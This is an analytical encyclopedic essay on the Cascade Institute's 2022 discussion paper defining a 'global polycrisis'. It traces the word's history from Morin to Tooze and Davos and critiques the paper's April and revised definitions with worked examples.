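# "What Is a Global Polycrisis?": the 2022 Cascade Institute paper by Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon

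## The paper, its authors and the rise of the word "polycrisis"

*What Is a Global Polycrisis?* is a short discussion paper that the Cascade Institute, a Canadian think tank, published in 2022. A polycrisis, loosely defined, is a set of crises that happen together and make one another worse. The standard example at the time began with the Covid-19 pandemic, which fed inflation by disrupting supply chains and pushing governments into heavy spending. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine shocked the energy and food markets while climate change was already hurting harvests. Many commentators had started to call this "the polycrisis", but few had said what would count as one. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon set out to supply a definition that researchers could use.

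The Institute is a non-profit at Royal Roads University in Victoria, British Columbia. Thomas Homer-Dixon, its founder and director, trained in international relations and conflict theory. He works on threats to global security such as economic instability and energy scarcity. Scott Janzwood, its research director in 2022, studies how scientists measure and communicate uncertainty. Michael Lawrence, who joined them for the second version, was then lead investigator of the Institute's polycrisis research programme. According to its *About the Polycrisis Program*, the Institute also coordinates a community of polycrisis researchers, so it has an interest in whether the word stays in use and how it is defined.

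### One title, two papers

The paper has two versions, with different authors and definitions. Version 1.1 of *What Is a Global Polycrisis?*, dated 27 April 2022, is by Janzwood and Homer-Dixon (2022). They define a global polycrisis as three or more interacting systemic risks that could end in catastrophe, and a systemic risk as a threat that arises within one system and can damage the working of others. The revised version, by Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, drops the minimum of three and refers to causally entangled crises in multiple global systems.

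*Global polycrisis*, the peer-reviewed successor by Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), cites the revised paper in its reference list as Version 2.0, from 2022. The revision's exact date is less clear, but it was very probably out by 12 December 2022, when Lawrence (2022) stated the new definition and linked to the paper in an article for general readers, *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword, but it could help us tackle the world's woes*.

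Both versions have the same main title, series number (2022-4) and web address, so a reference to "the Cascade Institute's definition" that doesn't specify the version could mean either of two quite different ideas. The April version's cover and the Institute's listing use the label "discussion paper", while the web address includes "technical paper". "Discussion paper" fits better, at least for the April version, which has five pages of argument and no data.

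### Where the word came from

"What Is a Global Polycrisis?" opens with a short, useful history of the word "polycrisis", though later writers have corrected some of the dates.

"What Is a Global Polycrisis?" starts its history of the word with the 1999 book *Homeland Earth*, by the French philosopher and complexity theorist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern. Morin and Kern argued that humanity's most vital problem was the "complex intersolidarity of problems, antagonisms, crises" rather than any single threat, and they named this the polycrisis. The 1999 book is the English translation. The French original, *Terre-Patrie*, came out in 1993 with "La Polycrise" as one of its subheadings, as Raj Patel (2026) points out in *Polycrisis: A Breviary*. The earlier date matters a little because it invites the reading, which Patel attributes to the historian Gary Gerstle, that the word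 was a response to the uncertainty after the Soviet collapse. Patel thinks the roots are older. Morin had been working on the idea of crisis since the French student protests of 1968 and the environmental movement that followed, and he published the first of six volumes on complexity in 1977.

Some sources place the origin earlier still. *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis* (Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 59 publications, dates the concept to the 1960s in its abstract. But its main text dates the term to 1999 and the modern form of the idea to 1970, when the Club of Rome, a circle of scientists and others worried about the limits of growth, listed 49 interconnected problems facing humanity. The abstract's date may refer to the Club's founding in 1968. The 1960s claim therefore concerns an ancestor of the idea and isn't evidence that anyone used the word "polycrisis"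 in that decade.

After Morin and Kern, the April version discusses the South African sociologist Mark Swilling, who took up the word in 2013 for interacting socio-economic, ecological and cultural crises that "defy reduction to a single cause". Swilling placed more emphasis than Morin and Kern on how these interactions multiply the total damage. The April version then turns to a 2019 special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*, which applied the word to the European Union's troubles in the 2010s: sovereign debt, refugees, Brexit and the rise of the far right. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon find this usage loose because it often meant only that several crises had arrived together, and they note that it confined the polycrisis to one region.

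They also cite a speech of February 2018 in which Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, said that the EU had "slowly but surely turned the page" on its polycrisis. Judging by that speech, Juncker used the word for a run of bad luck that had passed. But the philosopher Ville Lähde, in the essay *The polycrisis*, points to a speech from 2016, and Patel quotes two from that year. Juncker gave one to a congress of French mayors in May and the other to Greek businesses shortly afterwards, as Henig (2023) also records in *Polycrisis*. In the Greek speech Juncker listed security threats, the refugee crisis and the British referendum, and said that these challenges had not merely coincided but "also feed each other". Nearly every later definition has this interaction at its core. By starting with the 2018 speech, the April version makes the political use of the word look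 less substantial than it was.

The history ends with philanthropy. The Omega Resilience Funders Network, a group of donors, described the polycrisis as "the sum total of all stressors affecting planetary health" and sorted the stressors into three kinds. The biosphere stressors include climate change and biodiversity loss, the societal ones include poverty and war, and the technological ones include cyber threats, data threats to democracy, and "automation and AI". That phrase, quoted from the network, is the only mention of artificial intelligence in the April version. The network's ties to the Institute later grew closer. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2023) thank Omega among their funders in *Global Polycrisis*, the preprint of the 2024 article.

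Morin, Kern and Swilling all wrote of "the" polycrisis, a single condition that the world is already in. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon wanted to speak of "a" polycrisis, of which there might be several at once, because researchers cannot identify anything specific to study if the word covers everything that is going wrong.

### From a call for research to Davos

The discussion paper grew out of a larger project. In *A Call for An International Research Program on the Risk of a Global Polycrisis*, Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues (2022) asked what might be speeding up and synchronizing risks across the world's natural and social systems, and urged an international scientific effort to find out. Three of the five authors (Ortwin Renn, Johan Rockström and Jonathan Donges) worked at research institutes in Potsdam or Stockholm, and all five co-wrote the 2024 article with Lawrence. The call describes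 a global polycrisis as "a single, macro-crisis of interconnected, runaway failures" that irreversibly degrades humanity's prospects. Much of that wording reappears in the April definition. The Institute numbered the call 2022-3, directly before the discussion paper, which seems to be a companion piece defining what the proposed research field would study.

It is less certain when the authors first used the word. The paper repository SSRN lists the call as written on 16 December 2021, posted on 15 March 2022 and last revised on 20 July 2022, and the abstract now displayed there belongs to the July version. A differently worded abstract in a Potsdam institute's catalogue entry for the call also contains "global polycrisis" and appears to be older, but it is dated only 2022. The call probably used the word by March 2022, but it is unclear whether it did in December 2021. This matters little,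 because the historian Adam Tooze had already used the word in print by then.

Tooze, who teaches at Columbia University, did more than anyone to popularise the word. He came across it in Juncker's remarks about Europe in 2017, while finishing a book on the financial crisis, and used it in *Shutdown*, his September 2021 book on the Covid shock. It was also the subject of his first monthly column in the *Financial Times*, *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, on 28 October 2022. Tooze (2022) described a polycrisis as a situation in which very different shocks interact and together are "even more overwhelming than the sum of the parts". He wrote that a problem becomes a crisis when it "challenges our ability to cope and thus ...".

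Besides defining the term, Tooze argued in the column that people of every political colour in the 1970s could trace their worries to a single cause, whether late capitalism, too much growth or too little, and could therefore imagine a single sweeping fix. He claimed that the crises of the past 15 years no longer allowed this. Lawrence was unconvinced and replied in December that the fall of empires and the oil shocks of the 1970s also had many tangled causes. But Lawrence did think that human activity had pushed the planet's ecological systems out of balance to an unprecedented degree.

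Tooze's definition sets no minimum number of crises and no threshold of harm, and part of it concerns how events feel to the people living through them, so it would be hard to use for coding a dataset. The vagueness was more or less deliberate. Tooze wrote in *Polycrisis - thinking on the tightrope*, the newsletter that accompanied the column, that the need for such an unspecific term was itself a sign of how poorly people now understood their situation.

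The column credits Juncker and Morin and does not mention the Cascade Institute, but the newsletter does. In it, Tooze quoted the April definition in full, called the paper "an interesting report" and said that it had appeared "independently of any of my writing". He was still quoting the April wording at the end of October, which suggests that the revised version was not yet out or had not reached him. Tooze's use of the word was also independent of the Institute, since he got it from Juncker years before the Institute published anything on it. Others were using the word too. The newsletter mentions a paper by the international relations scholars Christopher Hobson and Matthew Davies, a new blog named after the word, and a lunch at which the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had talked about polycrisis with the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Wolf. Lähde adds that the word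 "reverberated" at the UN climate conference in Egypt that November.

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, then adopted the term. In January 2023 the World Economic Forum (2023) presented "polycrisis" to its online readers as a new word for something that had no name in the major dictionaries, although the word had appeared in *Terre-Patrie* thirty years earlier. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023*, published on 11 January, defines it in the chapter *Resource Rivalries* as "a cluster of related global risks with compounding effects", whose overall impact exceeds the sum of the parts. As an example, the chapter considers how shortages of food, water, metals and minerals could interact with political and economic risks. The outcome by 2030 would depend on how far countries cooperate and how fast they act on climate change. These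 two variables give four possible futures, the worst of which combines famine with wars over resources.

The Forum defined the term inconsistently. The chapter refers to "related global risks", but in *This is why 'polycrisis' is a useful way of looking at the world* (2023), an article built around an interview with Tooze at Davos, the Forum's editors wrote of "disparate crises" that interact. A risk may never cause harm, whereas a crisis already does, and the Cascade authors moved from one to the other between their two versions.

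The World Economic Forum probably took the word from Tooze's column. In its *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), the endnote to the definition cites the column, and none of the chapter's 36 notes cites the Cascade Institute. The April version of the paper and the Forum's report both define a polycrisis in terms of risks, but the Forum had been publishing reports on "global risks" since at least 2007 and needed no outside prompting to define it that way.

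### What the paper can take credit for

The spread of the word among politicians, journalists and business people owes little to the paper, and its authors have never said otherwise. *Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*, a newspaper article they wrote the month after Davos, credits Tooze with popularizing the term. In the 2024 article, Lawrence and colleagues date its widespread use to the Davos meeting and add that the surge brought broad criticism and more confusion than clarity. They are slightly generous to themselves when they write that Tooze and the Institute's researchers used the word, in the months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, for the combined effects of war, climate change and pandemic. Tooze had used it before the invasion, and the April version does not mention Ukraine.

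The paper's influence is easier to find among scholars. Other people had made the word famous, but the Institute supplied some of its scholarly content. Lähde took a definition and much of his history from the April version. Rakowski and colleagues date the sharp rise in scholarly attention to 2022 and the jump in general use to the Forum's report. They single out two definitions as especially influential, Tooze's and the one by Lawrence and his co-authors about degrading "humanity's prospects".

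In the autumn of 2025 Tooze, the word's chief popularizer, wrote in *Polycrisis revisited* that it still suited particular places, such as states caught in war and debt, but "no longer seems so apt" for the world in general. (He also wrote that he had coined it in 2022, though later in the same newsletter he calls it a "found concept" of Juncker's.) His main reason was that so much of the disruption had become intentional. "Crisis" comes from Greek medicine and suggests an illness that strikes blindly, and Tooze thought it a euphemism for what identifiable leaders were doing on purpose, above all in Gaza. Patel, writing in January 2026, agreed about the intent but kept the word. He argued that even a murder needs means, motive and opportunity, and that the simultaneous exhaustion of economic, social and ecological systems had provided them. Tooze had also changed his standard for the word.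 At Davos in 2023 he told the Forum that "polycrisis" was useful "because it's arm-waving", a way of pointing at many things at once. By 2025 he was warning that talk of crisis which never specifies its drivers can amount to "panicky arm-waving" and invite brute-force populist responses.

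## The April 2022 definition: three or more interacting systemic risks

Janzwood and Homer-Dixon define a global polycrisis as "any combination of three or more interacting systemic risks" that could set off a runaway failure of the planet's natural and social systems and leave humanity's prospects catastrophically and irreversibly worse. The definition depends on an older term, systemic risk, so the paper starts with that term.

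### What makes a risk systemic

The authors use "system of origin" for the system in which a systemic risk arises and "spillover systems" for those it spreads into. In their example, a drought cuts harvests in one region, food runs short in another, and the shortage sets off unrest and violence. This counts as one systemic risk, with one system of origin and two spillover systems. Causal chains in the earlier literature are rarely longer than this.

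In finance, "systemic risk" has a narrower meaning. Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, quote a widely accepted 2003 definition of it as the chance that an entire system breaks down rather than some of its parts. A collapse of the whole banking system would qualify even if nothing outside banking suffered. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon need the term to mean a threat that spreads to other systems, because in their account a polycrisis arises where several such threats meet.

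"What Is a Global Polycrisis?" lists four properties that all systemic risks share but gives no examples. Homer-Dixon's earlier paper with ten ecologists and environmental scientists, *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker et al., 2015), contains cases that fit each property. It examines the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and their aftermath.

Extreme complexity means that many causes act together and feed back on one another. For example, between 2006 and mid-2008 the average world price of food nearly doubled. Expensive oil had raised the cost of farming and encouraged farmers to grow biofuel crops instead of food. Grain stocks were already low, and Australia was in a long drought. Brazil, India and Vietnam then banned some food exports, which drove prices even higher.

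High nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. In late 2014 and early 2015, the world's oil supply exceeded demand by only 1 to 2 percent, yet the price fell by half. Nonlinearity also includes tipping points and hysteresis, where removing the cause of a change does not reverse it. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024), in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, a guide to the Institute's later approach, give the example of a rainforest that slowly dries out, flips to savannah and is then very hard to bring back.

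Systemic risks also cross the boundaries between countries, sectors and academic disciplines. Something close to the drought example happened in August 2010, when Russia banned grain exports after drought and record heat had damaged its crops. Grain prices surged within weeks, and by the following spring food worldwide cost on average 20 percent more than in 2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think these prices probably helped trigger the uprisings that began in Tunisia that December and spread to nearly ten countries.

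The last property is deep uncertainty about causes and consequences. By 2015, researchers still had not agreed on what triggered the global crisis of 2008. One possibility is that when petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, commuters could no longer afford to live in distant American suburbs and defaulted on their mortgages.

Janzwood and Homer-Dixon write that scholars have reached a consensus on these four properties, but they cite only three papers for the list, all with Ortwin Renn as an author. Renn also co-wrote the Institute's call for research. Liu and Renn repeat the claim of consensus in a 2025 review and cite the Cascade Institute, which makes the evidence circular. Their review also notes a 2015 complaint that definitions of systemic risk lack precision and clarity. The four properties are a reasonable description, but they are less useful for deciding which risks are systemic,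 because nobody has specified how complex or uncertain a risk must be to qualify.

### Why three?

In the April version, a polycrisis is the combined risk that emerges when systemic risks arise in several systems at once and interact. The authors return to the drought to illustrate this. In their scenario, rivalry between great powers leads one of them to interfere in elections in foreign countries where food shortages have already caused unrest. The combination could bring authoritarian governments to power and cause further instability, which could worsen the food crisis. Instability in many countries could also weaken international cooperation against future pandemics.

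The example shows interaction well, but it contains only two systemic risks, one starting with the drought and the other with great-power rivalry. Pandemics appear at the end, as a further problem that the world would handle less well. Unless they count as a third interacting risk, the paper's only worked example of a polycrisis does not meet the definition's minimum of three.

The authors give two reasons for requiring at least three risks. The prefix "poly-" means many or several, and the number of possible interactions "explodes" once there are three or more risks. Two interacting risks, such as a pandemic and climate change, may be complex, but in their view analysts don't need a new concept for them. They give no figures for the number of interactions, so the count below is not theirs. It assumes that every risk directly affects every other.

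| Interacting risks | One-way links | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 84 |

With *n* risks there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, since each risk can act on each of the others. A feedback loop is any route that leaves a risk and returns to it without passing through another risk twice. Three risks have five possible feedback loops. Each of the three pairs has one back-and-forth loop, and two more loops go around all three risks in opposite directions.

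The number of loops grows quickly as risks are added. Two risks that affect each other form a single loop, which an analyst can study in isolation. When three risks all affect one another, every link belongs to two loops, so weakening one link changes both. This is probably the best argument for a minimum of three, although "What Is a Global Polycrisis?" does not make it.

It doesn't justify a sharp threshold, though. The number of loops grows fivefold from two risks to three, but it also grows fourfold from three to four and from four to five. These counts assume that every risk affects every other. Three risks in a one-way chain have two links and no loops, which makes them simpler to analyse than two risks that keep worsening each other. The authors themselves describe each systemic risk as a dense network of causes, so even two can be very hard to understand together. The financial and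 energy crisis of 2008 involved two systems, and its trigger was still in dispute seven years later.

Whether events meet the threshold of three also depends on how the analyst groups them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe two crises in 2008, one linking finance with energy and the other linking food with energy, then remark that the two could count as one crisis of three systems because energy figures in both. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon concede that tracing a risk from its system of origin is an "often negotiated" exercise, but they don't apply the point to their own minimum. Three is a sensible convention for a word that begins with "poly-", but the Institute has since relaxed it in practice. Lawrence and colleagues describe how stresses, triggers and crises in "two or more systems" can combine.

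### Metronomes and synchronous failure

A polycrisis shares the four properties of systemic risks, and the authors add a fifth, synchronization. They compare it to several metronomes ticking at random on a light platform that can slide a little. Each swing nudges the platform, which nudges the other metronomes, and soon they all tick together. The authors argue that interacting risks synchronize in the same way and "go critical" at once or in quick succession.

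For the physics they cite an encyclopedia article by Pikovsky and Rosenblum (2007), *Synchronization*. It begins with the seventeenth-century scientist Christiaan Huygens, who hung two pendulum clocks from the same beam and found that they fell into step. The mathematics follows the gap between the two clocks' positions in their cycles, written Δφ:

dΔφ/dt = Δω + ε·q(Δφ)

Here Δω is the difference between the clocks' natural speeds, ε is how strongly they influence each other, and q is a function that repeats with each cycle. If the difference in speeds is small enough relative to the strength of the influence, the gap settles at a fixed value and the clocks stay in step. Otherwise they keep drifting apart.

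The classical theory of synchronization applies to self-sustained oscillators, which keep up a rhythm of their own even when left alone. Droughts, pandemics and wars have no such steady rhythm. The theory also covers chaotic systems and oscillators that build up slowly and discharge suddenly, so a financial system that goes through repeated booms and crashes might qualify. But these discharges must recur, whereas the April definition concerns an irreversible failure, and a civilization that can collapse only once has no cycle to synchronize.

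The analogy also doesn't establish why the crises coincide. Pikovsky and Rosenblum point out that the same random disturbance acting on several similar oscillators can synchronize them even if they don't interact. Several crises in one year could likewise share an outside cause without affecting one another, so their timing alone is not evidence of the interaction the definition requires. Synchronization doesn't explain the minimum of three risks either, since Huygens observed it in two clocks.

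*Synchronous failure* offers a better explanation that doesn't rely on oscillators. Homer-Dixon and colleagues start from three long-term trends. The human economy has become very large relative to the natural systems it depends on, its connections have become denser and faster, and its institutions and technologies have become more alike. These trends put slow-moving pressures, or stresses, on many systems at once. A system fails abruptly when the stress exceeds its capacity to cope, and dense connections then spread the damage to other systems.

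The authors trace this process in the events of 2008. Cheap credit had fed two decades of growth, which raised demand for oil. Cheap oil had made long supply chains affordable and tied the world's economies more closely together. By mid-2008, banks were accumulating bad mortgage debt faster than they could write it off, and the oil market had almost no slack. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June. The financial crisis then spread, demand collapsed, and oil fell below $50 by the end of the year. The two systems had become fragile together because each had put pressure on the other for years.

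This is a plausible account of one year. The authors present their larger claim, that such crises are becoming more common, as a set of propositions for others to test. They suggest listing the crises of the past century and looking for trends, but did not do so themselves. Both of their cases are crises that coincided. Without comparing these cases with periods when several systems were under stress but did not fail together, we can't tell how often the process leads to joint failure.

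The metronome analogy also fits the Institute's more recent work poorly. In a report on global stresses, the Cascade Institute (2025) describes triggers, the sudden events that tip a stressed system into crisis, as "largely random and unpredictable" in time and place. It looks for connections between crises mainly in stresses that several systems share. Shared stress could make many systems fragile in the same decade, but if triggers are random, there is no reason to expect those systems to fail in sync.

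### The catastrophe threshold and the four-way table

Under the April definition, a polycrisis is global only if it could do catastrophic and irreversible harm to humanity. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon borrow this "catastrophe threshold" from research on global catastrophic risks, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. Some scholars in that field set the threshold at the irreversible collapse of civilization. Others use a number, such as 10 percent of the world's population "lost or negatively affected", which was about 800 million people in 2022. Covid killed far fewer people than that but harmed far more, so it meets the 10 percent threshold only if people "negatively affected" count. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon do not choose between these standards.

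They do set out four kinds of threat in a table, which in slightly simplified form looks like this:

| Type | Systems of origin | Reach | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | One | Regional to global | Usually short of catastrophe, probably reversible |
| Global catastrophic risk | One | Global | Catastrophic and irreversible |
| Polycrisis | Three or more | Regional to global | Short of catastrophe, possibly reversible |
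| Global polycrisis | Three or more | Global | Catastrophic and irreversible |

An asteroid strike is a global catastrophic risk because it has a single origin and could devastate the whole world. The damage would spread through farming, trade and government, much as it would in a global polycrisis, but the table sorts threats by their origin.

The table has no row for two interacting risks. It goes from one system of origin straight to three, although the authors discuss the pairing of a pandemic with climate change. The gap is most awkward for the most severe risks. Two risks that together could destroy civilization would be neither a global catastrophic risk, which has one system of origin, nor a global polycrisis, which has at least three.

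The events of 2022 are harder to classify. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had separate origins, but much of the inflation came from those two and looks more like a spillover than a third risk. Climate change would be a better third, making three interacting risks with worldwide effects. The harm was terrible but probably fell short of an irreversible catastrophe, which puts 2022 in the row for an ordinary polycrisis. So the situation that made the word famous would be a polycrisis with global reach but not a "global polycrisis". Readers are unlikely to guess that "global" here describes severity as well as geography.

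The definition requires only the *potential* for catastrophe, and the war, for instance, might have become nuclear. The classification therefore depends on how remote a possibility counts, and the paper sets no minimum probability.

### A present danger or a future event?

The word "potential" raises a more basic problem, because the authors use "polycrisis" for two different things. The formal definition describes a combination of risks, which can exist today even if it never causes harm. The summary, however, describes what a global polycrisis will be like "should it occur", which makes it a future event. Elsewhere the authors call a polycrisis a combination of risks that "produces a single, emergent crisis", which suggests that the harm has begun.

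Whether the world was in a global polycrisis in April 2022 depends on the definition. It very likely was, and may have been for decades, if the term means a set of dangerous risks, but it plainly was not if the term means the catastrophe those risks could cause.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues had already offered a way to avoid this confusion in *Synchronous failure*, where they reserve "crisis" for events that actually cause significant harm. They note that this departs from ordinary usage, as in "Cuban Missile Crisis". Lawrence and colleagues take the same approach in their 2024 guide, where a section headed "Crisis, not risk" explains that the Institute prefers "crisis" because the word covers harm that is already unfolding.

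### "A" global polycrisis

Janzwood and Homer-Dixon end the April version by arguing for "a" rather than "the" global polycrisis. They warn that using the term for all systemic risks together would make it much like "the global problematique", an older label for the world's problems as a whole. They want researchers to be able to identify separate global polycrises, even overlapping ones.

This is a sound aim, since a researcher can compare several cases but can't compare the state of the whole world with anything. But the paper lacks a rule for telling where one polycrisis stops and the next begins. The definition covers "any combination" of three or more risks. Five risks that all interact contain sixteen such combinations: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and the full set. If each could end in catastrophe, each would be a separate global polycrisis. And if all of the world's systemic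 risks interact to some degree, the largest combination is all of them, which is "the" polycrisis again. To keep the cases apart, researchers would need a threshold for how strong an interaction must be before it counts, and the April definition doesn't give one.

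## The revised definition: causally entangled crises in multiple global systems

The revised definition centers on the interaction between crises. In their 2024 article, Lawrence and colleagues define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that is bad enough to "significantly degrade humanity's prospects", and they credit this definition to the 2022 revision. They also cite the revision's second page for the claim that interacting crises do different and generally worse harm than each would do alone. The 2024 article explains the terms most fully.

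### The parts of the definition

Lawrence and colleagues define a crisis as a sudden event or series of events that significantly harms many people in a fairly short time. This definition excludes near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also excludes slavery and imperialism, which caused immense suffering for centuries but did so as stable systems.

The authors have a political reason for this strictness. A government that declares a crisis can often justify measures outside normal politics, and they hope that objective criteria, based on harm that has actually occurred, would make the word harder to abuse. They haven't yet supplied those criteria. They also apply the definition loosely when they list climate change among the world's crises. By their own account, global heating is a slow pressure, and only its abrupt effects, such as floods and heat waves, are sudden enough to be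 crises.

A global system is a set of connected parts that forms a whole and extends over virtually all of humanity or the planet. The authors divide the world into eight such systems by function and call this "one plausible schema" among others. The number of systems in crisis depends on which division the analyst uses.

Causal entanglement means that crises in different systems affect how each other develops and how much harm each does. The authors name four things that can carry a crisis from place to place: energy, matter, information and living organisms. A hurricane can involve all four. Its winds bring floodwater, the floodwater spreads disease, and news of the disaster may cause panic. Crises can also spread when something necessary stops flowing, as when a power cut leaves homes unheated in winter.

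"Humanity's prospects" is the least precise term in the definition. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon deliberately left the threshold of harm "somewhat ambiguous" so that later research could refine it. The harm can be mass deaths or a long, widespread decline in the quality of life.

### What changed from the April version

The April definition covered risks that might end in catastrophe, whereas the revised one requires crises that are already doing harm. This change removes the earlier confusion between a present danger and a future event, and gives researchers something to observe. By 2024 the authors could argue that the world was in a global polycrisis and list its parts, including the after-effects of Covid, high inflation with low growth, volatile food and energy markets, and extreme weather.

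The revised definition makes the term "polycrisis" less useful for early warning. A dangerous set of risks no longer counts as a polycrisis until it causes harm, although prevention would be most useful before then. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon partly make up for this by keeping the term "systemic risk" for the ways slow pressures could lead to a crisis.

The change from "three or more" to "multiple" matters less than it seems. In a footnote, Lawrence and colleagues concede that two systems are technically enough but say analysts can study such a pair without the concept. They repeat the April argument that the possible interactions multiply from three upwards. The new wording covers two interacting risks, which the April table omitted, but it no longer sets a clear minimum.

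The revised definition also changes which systems are counted. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon counted the systems in which risks begin, so they treated the whole chain in their drought example as one systemic risk because it had one origin. The revised definition counts the systems in crisis, wherever the trouble started. A similar chain on a global scale could therefore be a global polycrisis. The aftermath of an asteroid strike could also be one if the resulting crises made one another worse. This makes the revised definition much broader, though Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon do not draw attention to the change.

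They also dropped the requirement of irreversible catastrophe. "Global" now describes only how far a polycrisis reaches, so the events of 2022 can qualify without threatening civilization. This gives researchers past cases to compare. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon suggest the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09 as earlier global polycrises, though they acknowledge that some may dispute how global these were. At the regional scale they cite the collapse of Bronze Age societies in the 12th century BC. The new threshold is much vaguer, so two researchers could agree on all the facts about the 1970s and still disagree about whether humanity's prospects had become "significantly" worse.

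The authors still allow for several separate polycrises at once, but they speculate that the connections between them will grow and that unresolved polycrises will probably merge into one. If so, the separate cases that Janzwood and Homer-Dixon wanted to study would become harder to find.

### More than several crises at once

Lawrence and colleagues argue that the crises in a polycrisis must affect one another enough to produce harm that is different from, and usually greater than, the sum of the harms they would cause separately. They reject Collins Dictionary's definition, "the simultaneous occurrence of several catastrophic events", and the popular image of a "perfect storm", because both would include crises that coincide by chance.

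An invented example shows what this means. Suppose one crisis would do 10 units of harm by itself and another would do 6. When both occur and interact, they do 22. The separate harms add up to 16, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 6:

22 − (10 + 6) = 6

Analysts can observe only the total harm of 22. They have to estimate the 10 and the 6, which are the harms each crisis would have caused without the other. Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal. If the true figures were 13 and 9, the total of 22 would include no extra harm.

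It is also unclear which imaginary world to use for the comparison. In a longer version of his December 2022 article, Lawrence compares the joint harm with the harm the crises would do "were their host systems not so deeply interconnected". This means imagining weaker connections, a bigger change than removing one crisis. Connections can also relieve a crisis, as when a country with a failed harvest imports food, so a crisis could do more harm in a less connected world. If the first crisis would do 14 units of harm there, the extra harm falls from 6 to 2.

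The definition also doesn't specify how to count the second crisis's separate harm when the first crisis causes it. The second crisis would not have happened by itself, so its separate harm could count as zero, which makes the extra harm 12. Its separate harm could also count as 6, the harm it would have done if something else had caused it.

Interaction between crises can even reduce harm. Lawrence and colleagues imagine a stock market crash that disrupts communications and so slows panic selling. In a real case from 2008, the financial crisis cut demand for oil and brought down its very high price. This is presumably why the authors write that joint harm is "usually" greater. Strictly, they require only that it be different, and almost any interaction would make it different.

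Homer-Dixon and Rockström (2022) were bolder in *What happens when a cascade of crises collide?*, a newspaper essay from that November. They wrote that entangled crises were causing damage "much greater than the sum of their individual harms". As evidence that things had gone wrong, they cited rising hunger, migration and conflict, and a fall in average life expectancy from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.96 in 2021. These figures measure total harm, not how much of it came from interaction between the crises. Covid deaths probably explain most of the fall in life expectancy, which also predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

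A more practical test is whether one crisis would have gone differently without the other. Researchers can often answer this for a particular link, even when they can't put a number on the total. Lawrence and colleagues recommend process tracing, in which a researcher follows a sequence of events to find out how each step led to the next. This method suits cases with no close precedent for comparison.

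### How crises start and spread

The 2024 article begins with a crisis in a single system, using the image of a ball in a basin. The ball is the system's current state. Stabilizing feedbacks, which are causal loops that counteract a change, keep it in the basin. Stresses such as rising debt or inequality weaken those feedbacks over years or decades and make the basin shallower. A trigger, which lasts days or months, knocks the ball out. The system is in crisis until the ball rolls back or settles in another basin.

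The stresses behind the 2008–09 financial crisis included a growing worldwide trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing. Major financial institutions held one another's securities, which tied their fortunes together. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing major banks, slashing interest rates and pumping money into the economy. The world economy then settled into a new state of weak demand and low growth, which lasted until Covid.

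The model explains why a modest shock can do great damage at one time and little at another. But it is easier to apply after a crisis than before one, because the authors offer no way to measure how shallow a basin has become. Stresses and triggers can also be hard to tell apart because, as the authors note, a trigger is sometimes just the last increment of a stress, as when gradual warming tips part of the climate system into a new state.

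To explain how crises spread between systems, Lawrence and colleagues borrow from ecology. Rocha and colleagues had compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems and found three ways they were connected, which the 2024 article calls common stresses, domino effects and inter-systemic feedbacks. A common stress weakens several systems at once. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off or alters a crisis in another. An inter-systemic feedback is a loop in which the effects return to the system where they began. For example, a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the failing hospitals make the pandemic worse, which makes the loop self-reinforcing.

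The authors also describe six simpler interactions, from which researchers can build up these larger patterns:

| Interaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems share a stress | An ageing population strains both healthcare and the economy |
| Systems share a trigger | Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in energy and food |
| Stresses affect each other | Food insecurity deepens poverty, which makes food harder to afford |
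| A stress creates a trigger elsewhere | Global heating disrupts habitats, so an animal virus is more likely to infect people |
| A crisis creates a stress or trigger elsewhere | Covid deepened inequality, and government spending in response triggered inflation |
| Crises affect each other | Conflict diverts resources from climate action, while climate damage makes conflict worse |

This list is useful because it makes researchers state what kind of link they are claiming. It doesn't show that any particular link exists or how strong it is.

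### The pandemic, the war and the climate

The article's main example combines the Covid-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. Global heating was already straining food production when the pandemic began. The pandemic caused a healthcare crisis, and overstretched hospitals made the pandemic worse. Governments spent heavily to protect their economies, which helped set off inflation. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, together with the sanctions that followed, then triggered energy and food crises.

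The energy shock came when prices were already rising and food was short. Lawrence argues that both conditions multiplied its impact, and traces some of the food shortfall to climate change and some of the inflation to pandemic spending. This interaction is the example's best evidence of entanglement, because the same war would probably have done less economic harm if inflation had been low and food plentiful. The war could also worsen climate change by drawing money and attention away from cutting emissions.

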